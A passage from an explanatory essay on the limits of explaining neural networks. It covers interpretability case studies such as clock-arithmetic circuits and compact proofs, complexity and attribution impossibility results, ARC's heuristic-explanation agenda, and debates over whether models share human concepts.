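Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a stronger conclusion by a different route. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose we can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an *expert system*, a program that follows explicit if-then rules.
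4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model can do, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that what makes language models valuable is exactly the part that such rules can't capture.

Expert systems were the leading approach to artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules for computers to follow. This worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. According to Cheng, it failed because the rules captured only the shallowest and most regular part of what experts know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had written in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell", and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this later history "Polanyi's Revenge".

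Cheng illustrates the difficulty with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on his blade, the gap between the bones and the direction of the muscle fibres, and each of these affects how he should handle the others. He can't write this down for an apprentice, who has to learn by practising. The clinical psychologists and stockbrokers who misreported how they weighed different factors had a milder form of the problem.

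This history is good evidence that experts can't state all their rules, but step 4 requires much more. In step 3, an expert system is *any* set of readable rules that could exist, while the ones that failed contained only the rules that people managed to write, mostly by asking specialists. Rules that researchers worked out from a language model's weights wouldn't depend on what specialists could say. If those rules described the model's behaviour on every input, as step 2 requires, a computer following them would be exactly as capable as the model.

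We even know that such rules exist. Yampolskiy points out that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. So step 4 is false if it covers all readable rules. Cheng could limit the argument to rules that people can *understand*, but the failure of expert systems shows only that interviews didn't produce an understandable set of rules that could match a language model. To show that no such set exists, Cheng would need something like the compression argument.

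Cheng also argues that language and logic are discrete while a network is continuous, so describing a network in words always loses something. For example, no geometric term exactly describes the shape of a watermelon. But a formula can describe a continuous curve, and a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the network is already discrete. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Cheng cites, doesn't prevent a language model from explaining itself. The theorem limits what formal systems can prove about arithmetic, and doesn't stop a program from printing a complete copy of its own code. Cheng thinks that asking a larger system to explain the model wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to explain the larger system. But nobody has to explain the larger system if people can check its explanation themselves.

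Even if all five steps worked, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because they would show only that no set of rules covers everything a language model can do. Many of its valuable abilities might still have explanations. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of networks are useful for science and safety.

### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have worked out the rules that some small networks learned without help from specialists. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines the best-known case, a network that does *modular addition*. This is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock, 11 + 4 = 3.

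Nanda's group used a clock with 113 hours. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, but with only one layer. Its layer sizes imply about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. As in *Grokking*, the network memorised these first, and could do nearly all the others after about 10,000 passes through the data.

By then it had learned to turn each number into an angle, add the two angles, and find the number at the resulting position on the clock. We can follow the method on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 11 and 4, we start with angles of 330° and 120°. The network uses the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

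cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For our two angles, rounding to two decimal places, these give:

cos(330° + 120°) = 0.87 × (−0.50) − (−0.50) × 0.87 = 0

sin(330° + 120°) = (−0.50) × (−0.50) + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. To separate them, the network does the same calculation with all the angles multiplied by another number and adds up the scores. Here is what happens on our clock if we use the original angles and then multiply them by 5:

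| Possible answer | Score with original angles | Score with angles × 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network with 113 hours used five multiples: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

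"Add the numbers and take the remainder" predicts the network's answers almost perfectly without any trigonometry. It would be an excellent explanation by Rao's definition, but it leaves out how the network computes those answers. To test whether the trigonometry describes that computation, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internals. They replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with simple formulas built from sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change. When they removed any one of the five multiples from its output, it did much worse. When they removed everything except those five, its remaining error fell by 70%.

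The explanation is therefore short and largely faithful, and most of what it leaves out slightly hurt the network's performance. It is incomplete because the formulas didn't fit the other 79 hidden units well, so the paper's claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm is a little strong. But the explanation is far shorter than a list of the network's 226,000 weights, so the number of weights was a very poor guide to how much there was to explain.

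A skeptic can fairly reply that the researchers chose a task with a short solution. They also needed a lot of manual work to find it, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

### Other small networks

Later work found related methods in other small networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from clock arithmetic to other operations, including ways of rearranging a set of objects. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, networks trained with different settings learned different circuits, even for modular addition. An explanation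 of one network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers.

Modular multiplication looked much harder to explain than modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warned that modular operations other than addition would be hard to analyze exactly, because some have no analytical algorithm. Researchers found that networks trained to multiply used a dense mixture of frequencies, while the addition network had used only a few.

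*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this complexity came from the method of analysis. The researchers had been looking for patterns suited to addition. With a method suited to multiplication, the paper found a sparse pattern and a short explanation: the network turns multiplication into addition.

The trick is the same as with logarithms. On a clock with seven hours, we can write every number from 1 to 6 as a power of 3:

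| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 6 by 4, we add their powers, 3 and 4, and get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 7 counts as 1, and the number with power 1 is 3. This is correct because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network can do this addition on a clock, much as the adding network did.

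This example shows why we shouldn't conclude that a network has no short explanation just because researchers haven't found one. It also shows how hard the search can be, since the task was simple and researchers had known about logarithms for centuries.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

People can easily overestimate how much a short explanation explains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove its accuracy without checking every input.

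Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks mostly do this with *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much it draws from each input. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. If the largest number is 40 and the next is 37, the 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 37, and the network copies the 40 to the output.

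There are nearly 17 million possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them and requires no understanding. Shorter proofs use facts about the network to deal with many inputs at once, and they assume that any part they don't explain behaves in the worst possible way. These are average results for three of the 102 types of proof:

| Type of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
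|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's main structure | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use most of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower, so the researchers clearly understood something important about the networks. The last figure, 70.2%, is the accuracy this explanation can guarantee without further checking, not the networks' actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that when an explanation was more faithful, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. This makes the method useful for comparing explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's causal mechanism.

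But the shortest proofs had a problem that could be much worse in large networks. The explanation simplified several parts of the network, which left small errors in each. These errors mostly didn't build up, but the researchers had no short explanation of why not, so the proof had to assume that they did, which made the guarantee worthless in some cases. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, this part of a network is like the random tables.

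That would be a serious problem for anyone who needs a guarantee for every input, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how a network works. They can remove the noise and measure what changes, as Nanda's group did. Gross and colleagues suggest that proofs could similarly give up worst-case guarantees and rely on what typically happens, but leave larger networks and more complex tasks to future work.

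A language model also has to store a huge number of facts, such as the spelling of "yacht" or the date of a battle. No simple rule produces these facts, so the skeptic is right that a complete account of the model would be far too long for anyone to take in. A short explanation of how the model uses its facts could still be possible if the model relies on a manageable number of methods, but researchers have traced only some of the methods in large models so far.

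## Whether an explanation can be found and checked

Researchers at first missed the short explanation of the network that multiplies in clock arithmetic. A skeptic can accept that large networks also have explanations but doubt that anyone will find them or be able to tell a true one from false ones that fit the same observations.

### Too many places to look

Suppose a network has 30 components, and a researcher wants the smallest group of them that produces some behaviour by itself. Each component is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible groups. A computer that tests a million groups a second would take about 18 minutes to try them all. But every extra component doubles the number of groups, and with 60 components the same computer would take about 36,500 years.

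A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route between two towns without trying every route. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For a large family of problems called *NP-complete*, anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for one of these problems would give us a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

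Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to questions like those a refused applicant might ask. They considered systems that take yes-or-no facts and answer yes or no. Some were decision trees, which ask one question after another, and some were linear models, which add up points for each fact. Others were *multilayer perceptrons*, simple neural networks in which each layer of units passes numbers to the next. In this table, "hard" means that no tractable method exists if P ≠ NP:

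| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it, whatever the other facts are? | Hard | Tractable | Probably harder still |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee it? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| With some facts fixed, how many combinations of the others would the system approve? | Tractable | Hard | Hard |

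To find the smallest change with a linear model, the bank ranks the facts by how many points the applicant would gain from changing each one, then changes them in that order until she passes. This doesn't work for a neural network, because two changes can reverse a decision together even if neither has any effect alone. Counting combinations is hard for both kinds of model, but a fast method can approximate the count for linear models. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for neural networks.

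These results are about how much work a computer has to do, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that they measure human understanding. For example, anyone can follow a path through a decision tree, and the facts on that path guarantee the decision. The computation is hard only when the goal is to find the *smallest* set of facts that guarantees it.

The hardness also matters less when the explanation is short. If a bank holds 100 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, there are only 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer can try them all. There are about 17 trillion ways to change ten, but an applicant would have little use for an explanation with that many changes.

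Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, face similar problems. They often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output is computationally hard even for a single input. Many of the searches stay hard even when the researcher accepts an approximate answer, and limiting the circuit's size often doesn't help.

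More modest goals are tractable. One is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one component whose removal would change that output. With 30 components, a researcher can switch them off one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. This takes at most 30 runs instead of a billion. The remaining circuit may include many components that do nothing, but it can't reproduce the output without the one that was switched back on.

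The hardness results are all about the *worst case*. Each proof shows that someone could build a network in which finding the explanation amounts to solving a known hard puzzle. Nobody has shown whether training produces networks like these or easier ones. Software solves many large NP-complete problems in practice because real cases often have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks have some structure too, but ordinary training does nothing to make them easy to search. If P ≠ NP, no fast method always finds the best explanation. Some methods may still usually find a good one, but researchers then have to check what they find.

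### One score for each input

Many people who want an explanation use *feature attribution* instead of searching for circuits. This method scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. Medical researchers have used it in work on clinical trials and cancer diagnosis.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output, are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between this output and a baseline, such as the average output. When a model simply adds up the separate effects of its inputs, a linear method scores each input as if it were the only one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods can be useless for working out what would happen if an input changed.

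Suppose a system rates applicants from 0 to 100 on income alone. It gives 30 to someone earning the baseline income of €20,000 and 70 to an applicant earning €40,000. Since income is the only input, completeness fixes income's score at 70 − 30 = +40. That score would be the same whether earning €41,000 would raise her rating to 75 or lower it to 65. She would naturally take the score as a sign that earning more would help, but it could lower her rating.

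The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might behave near a given input. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, there will be two models, one behaving each way, that get the same score. So someone who has only the scores can't be sure of telling the two behaviors apart better than by guessing. For example, if a test that uses only the scores detects an effect at least 80% of the time in every model that has it, the test will also report the effect at least 80% of the time in some model that lacks it.

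This too is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks, using eight standard datasets. They tested whether each method could be used to predict if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Methods based only on small changes around the case being explained, such as measuring the slope of the output, sometimes did better on tables of data. No method did much better than guessing on images, but each input was a single pixel, which few people would ask about.

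Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then changing the input and running the model many times, which is essentially the check Norvig suggested. Their paper cites a clinical-trial study that took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The scores can't establish that, but rerunning the model without each rule could. The theorem is a good reason to distrust one popular kind of summary, but it doesn't show that such questions can't be answered.

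Other results about attribution are similarly limited in scope. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail on very simple functions, but it also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about rankings of inputs. If income and savings usually rise together, two equally accurate systems may rely on them in opposite orders. No single ranking can then be faithful to both systems unless it leaves that pair unranked. A computer has checked the core proof. The result means a regulator can't count on the explanation staying the same each time a bank retrains its system, but it doesn't prevent the bank from giving a faithful ranking for the system that refused a particular applicant.

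### Two circuits for the same answers

Rerunning a system can show which inputs matter, but often not how the system combines them. *Exclusive-or*, the simplest case of parity, answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is true. Circuit 1 computes this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Circuit 2 checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the two circuits work like this:

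| A | B | At least one | Both | Circuit 1 | A without B | B without A | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits give the same output for every possible input, so we can tell them apart only by looking inside. That should work, because only Circuit 1 has a component that detects when both inputs are true. If we switch that component off, Circuit 1 answers yes when both inputs are true.

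Looking inside a trained network may not show which explanation of it is right. In experiments presented at a 2025 conference, researchers trained small multilayer perceptrons on functions of this kind and listed every candidate explanation, which is feasible only for tiny networks. They tried two common strategies: finding a circuit and then working out what it computes, and starting with a possible algorithm and then searching the network for it. Both produced more than one explanation that passed the tests. With the first, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

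Having more than one explanation can be harmless. A network might contain two circuits that do the same job, in which case an explanation of either one is true but incomplete. It is more troubling if a single circuit has two incompatible interpretations, because at most one can be faithful. So Rudin's objection that people may just pick the explanation they want to be correct applies to some extent even to researchers who study a network's internals.

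Their best reply is to find a test that would come out differently under the rival explanations, such as switching off the "both" component. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out an explanation. Nanda's group could test its account of the adding network on thousands of sums, and used that account to predict in detail what would happen if they removed particular frequencies. A false explanation would be less likely to pass all those tests. But larger networks also have many more candidate explanations, so it isn't clear whether the problem gets better or worse with size.

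### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

On a more radical view, some systems have no high-level explanation to find. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding its result always takes about as much computation as running the process.

A well-known puzzle about whole numbers illustrates this. You start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 from 27. Nobody has found a simple general formula for the number of steps or proved that none exists.

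In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball applies Wolfram's idea to neural networks. Training, like evolution, keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it. Ball quotes Wolfram's view that we can trace every step of such a system but can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it is doing. Wolfram also thinks that if we forced machine learning to stay understandable, it would lose access to irreducible processes and probably much of its success. Ball concludes that if Wolfram is right, there is a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it.

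But irreducibility limits prediction, which is different from explanation. Someone who knows the rule for the number puzzle can't foresee how long 27 will take, but can explain every step afterwards. Predicting a single output of a neural network usually takes little compute, because we can just run the network. If a network were irreducible, no shorter account would cover its behavior on many inputs at once, though a single decision could still have a short explanation.

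Ball doesn't prove that trained networks are irreducible. The network that does modular (clock) addition is mostly reducible, since we can predict its answers with simple arithmetic. A large language model could have some parts with a short explanation and others that work without one.

Ball also cites a more practical worry from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. A network may contain a great many *features* (internal patterns that stand for something) that occur too rarely for researchers to pick out. Olah compares them to dark matter. Each might have a simple explanation, but researchers would have to find the feature first.

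### Explanations written for machines

If P = NP, all of these searches would become easy. In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls arguing that this would make things worse. We could find the smallest logic circuit for planning a travelling salesman's route, but we would have "no clue why that circuit works".

Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, replied that we could also find the shortest proof that the circuit does what we want, and do the same for any other true claim about it. People might not be able to follow the proofs, but they could check them with software. Fortnow accepts that we might then be able to answer any question about how the circuit works without understanding it. That overstates the method a little, because it only helps when the answer has a proof of manageable length.

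*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that does theoretical research on AI safety, describes a plan to get something similar without P = NP. The center expects that neural networks will in general be far too complex for people to understand fully. It wants to write explanations in a formal language, so that an algorithm can use them to estimate how a network will behave. An explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

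An explanation can be used to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. All three hold with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating the risk by random testing alone would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million tests in total.

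This estimate relies on there being no hidden connection between the three conditions, which is usually very hard to prove. Similarly, Gross and colleagues couldn't find a short proof that small errors in their explanation don't build up. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* builds on *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and proposes assuming by default that there is no hidden structure. The resulting *heuristic explanation* guarantees nothing, and anyone can overturn it by pointing out a connection it leaves out.

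The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for a reason. A trained network's success is also far too unlikely to be chance, since a network with random weights would do much worse, and this is a reason to believe that an explanation for it exists.

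To make the idea precise, the organisation uses *reversible* logic circuits, which turn different input strings of bits into different output strings, so that no information is lost. A circuit that works on 30 bits has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do produce none, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

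The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that every circuit with this property has a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a single fast program that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint of reasonable length makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim that most computer scientists doubt. Allowing some wrong acceptances makes the conjecture much weaker.

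The conjecture doesn't require a reason for every coincidence. Jacob Hilton, the organisation's vice-president of research, points out that if ten bits are enough to describe any one of about a thousand possible coincidences, and each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten should happen for no reason.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if it is true, it can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even a proof would be of limited use, because the conjecture concerns circuits rather than trained networks, and a suitable hint might exist that nobody could find. To avoid having to search a finished network, the organisation proposes building the explanation during training. It hopes that for every training method there is an explaining method that tracks the network as it develops and takes at most about as long as the training.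 This could roughly double the computing time, and it wouldn't help with a network whose training nobody had recorded.

The first results are about simpler problems. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported that its methods could compete with random testing at estimating how much of a space satisfies several randomly chosen conditions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes another setting for the conjecture, networks with random weights and very large layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) then presented a method that beat random testing on wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. It leaves open whether similar methods can even match random testing as random networks get very deep, or when they are narrow and the estimate has to be very precise. Trained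 networks are a further challenge, and according to the paper, explaining them will probably require access to their training.

This is real progress. The results show that one can sometimes estimate a network's behaviour from its structure when that structure is mostly random. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the results don't yet show that anyone can find and write down what a trained network has learned. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls its agenda "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

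If the bet succeeds, whether the system counts as explainable will depend on who needs the explanation. An engineer who wants to know the probability of a rare disaster doesn't have to read the explanation, as long as the algorithm's estimates are reliable. The algorithm might also detect when a network gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, another use the organisation has in mind. A rejected applicant can't use an explanation as large as the network. At best, someone could use it to check a short answer written for her, and she would have to trust the checking program.

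The organisation agrees with the skeptic that people probably won't fully understand these systems. So even if it succeeded, the skeptic's conclusion about explanations *for people* would still hold, at least for whole systems, but people would have less reason to fear what they couldn't understand.

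## Whether people could grasp a capable system's concepts

Researchers might find and verify a short explanation of a system and still not understand the explanation. For example, a chess program might move its queen because the move increases some quality of the position that no player has ever noticed. A system that outperforms people may do so partly by using concepts they lack, and an explanation that replaces these with familiar ones could leave out the reason it performs better. This worry grows as systems improve, although better methods of analysis might help researchers find explanations.

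The argument needs more than unfamiliar concepts, because people learn unfamiliar concepts all the time. It needs concepts that people can't learn.

### Machine-only and alien concepts

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes *shared* concepts, which both the machine and the person interpreting it have, from *machine-only* concepts, which the person lacks, at least for now. The features that distinguish male from female retinas were probably machine-only until ophthalmologists learned some of them. *Alien* concepts are machine-only concepts that nobody could translate into terms people understand. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research can't fully succeed.

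Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought. The paper doesn't define the complexity class and acknowledges that it doesn't argue for either form. It presents the principle as necessary for mechanistic interpretability to work.

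Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. By analogy, the principle is that minds above some level may be able to understand one another. But simulating a system is different from understanding it, since a person could work through every multiplication in a network without learning why the output was right. The principle needs a kind of universality that applies to understanding, and nobody has yet defined one.

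A single alien concept that mattered to a system's behaviour would refute the strong form. To show they had found one, researchers would need a pattern inside a network that changes the output when removed and that people fail to learn even with excellent teaching. The second condition is hard to establish, because the teaching could always have been better. An optimist can also say that any system with such a concept belongs to a higher complexity class, and until someone defines that class, no evidence can refute the strong form.

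The weak form is easier to test. If researchers' methods kept improving but they could explain less and less of what each new system did, that would be good evidence against the weak form.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah expected something like this to happen eventually, but only after a long period in which systems became easier to interpret. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah commented on the post that the account was fairly accurate.

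The curve plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are. It starts high, because anyone can read a very simple model, such as one that adds up points for each fact about an applicant. It then falls, because somewhat larger models are still too small to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity, models can form clearer concepts, so the curve rises again. Olah's evidence was that he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human level. Beyond that, he thought concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve would fall again.

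Hubinger suspected that the second fall in interpretability depends on who is interpreting. If people had help from other AI systems, interpretability might level off or keep rising instead. That would help people supervise a system, but it wouldn't make the concepts more familiar to an unaided person.

Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and found the evidence for the rise weak. Image classifiers seem to use concepts close to ours, but researchers mostly didn't know how the networks construct them. When they searched widely for the image that most strongly activates a particular unit, they often got something bizarre, which suggests they had misunderstood what the unit represents. He also pointed out that clear concepts can be hard to find. Our own concepts are clear to us, but neuroscientists can't recover their details from the brain's wiring.

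Later models are hard to place on the curve because it was a sketch of what Olah expected and its vertical axis has no agreed measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only to a chosen degree of precision, on a chosen measure, so a model's height on the curve depends on both choices. Models are also hard to place on the horizontal axis because their abilities are uneven. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is far better than any person at chess but can't read a sentence, while current language models are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. One model could therefore be at the peak for some of its abilities and past it for others.

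What a system learns from may also matter as much as how capable it is. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so learning human concepts is useful at every level of ability. When someone asked Olah where he would put AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, he speculated that it had abstractions no human player has, and he hoped people could learn them with effort.

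### The case for convergence

Optimists have a reason to expect even very capable systems to share most of our concepts. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. A flask of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone deciding whether it is safe to pick up needs only its temperature. Nearly everything else about the molecules makes no difference at a distance. A machine that has to predict what the flask will do should therefore end up with something like our concept of temperature.

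Which summaries are useful still depends on what a learner can sense and what it needs to do. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, so a tick's world consists largely of differences in warmth and a bat's of echoes. The hypothesis is most convincing for machines that face the same problems as people.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offered evidence for a related idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one has learned only from images and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. For Huh and colleagues, the ideal is a shared statistical model of reality that all the networks are approaching.

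To compare two networks, the researchers use pictures with captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. The two lists can't be compared number by number, because the same position doesn't represent the same thing in both. The researchers instead compare which items each model treats as similar. For each picture, they find the ten pictures that the vision model places nearest to it. They do the same for its caption with the language model, then count how many of the ten items are in both groups. If three are, the score is 0.3, and the average score over all the items measures how well the models agree.

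Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135, meaning the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.01.

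Koepke and colleagues think that even this agreement is less impressive than it looks. With only about a thousand pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car because the set contains hardly anything else like a car. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When the team searched 15 million items, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score didn't fall this way for pairs of models that both used images or both used text, so the larger set doesn't lower every score. Text and image models still agreed when the team compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details within each category differently.

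Researchers disagree about whether the trend has continued. Koepke and colleagues report that agreement levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that agreement keeps rising with newer models if captions are clean and informative, but remains well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. Both results could be right, because models might increasingly agree about broad categories and still disagree about details.

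The choice of measure also matters. Another common one, *centred kernel alignment*, compares the whole pattern of similarities among items. Gröger and colleagues (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) show that scores on this measure rise with network size for reasons that have little to do with what the networks represent. After correcting for this, they found little sign of overall convergence, though agreement about near neighbours remained. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on the same measure, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Since an untrained network has no concepts, a high score can't show that two networks share any.

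The same paper found that language models agree mostly in the early stages, where they process their input, and much less in how they reason about it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. For each word, its method finds the direction of internal activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly aligns these directions in a language model with those in a vision model. The researchers then took the direction for an object from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both text and images. The second model reported the object only in that region. This is better evidence than similar neighbours because adding the direction changed the model's output. But the second model had also learned from text, and the test involved naming objects,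 where agreement is most expected.

Similar structure also does not guarantee shared meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem*. If a pattern responds to foxes and sometimes to small orange dogs, it might represent foxes and be wrong about the dogs, or it might correctly represent "fox or small orange dog". Even if two networks responded alike to every test picture, that would not settle which of these each one represents.

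Even complete agreement among machines wouldn't show that they share our concepts, since they could all have learned the same alien ones. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) provides some evidence that they do share ours, finding that what vision and language models have in common reflects fine distinctions that people also make. But these models learned from photographs and text that people produced, which may explain the resemblance. A better test would use a system that learned without any human examples.

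### What AlphaZero knows about chess

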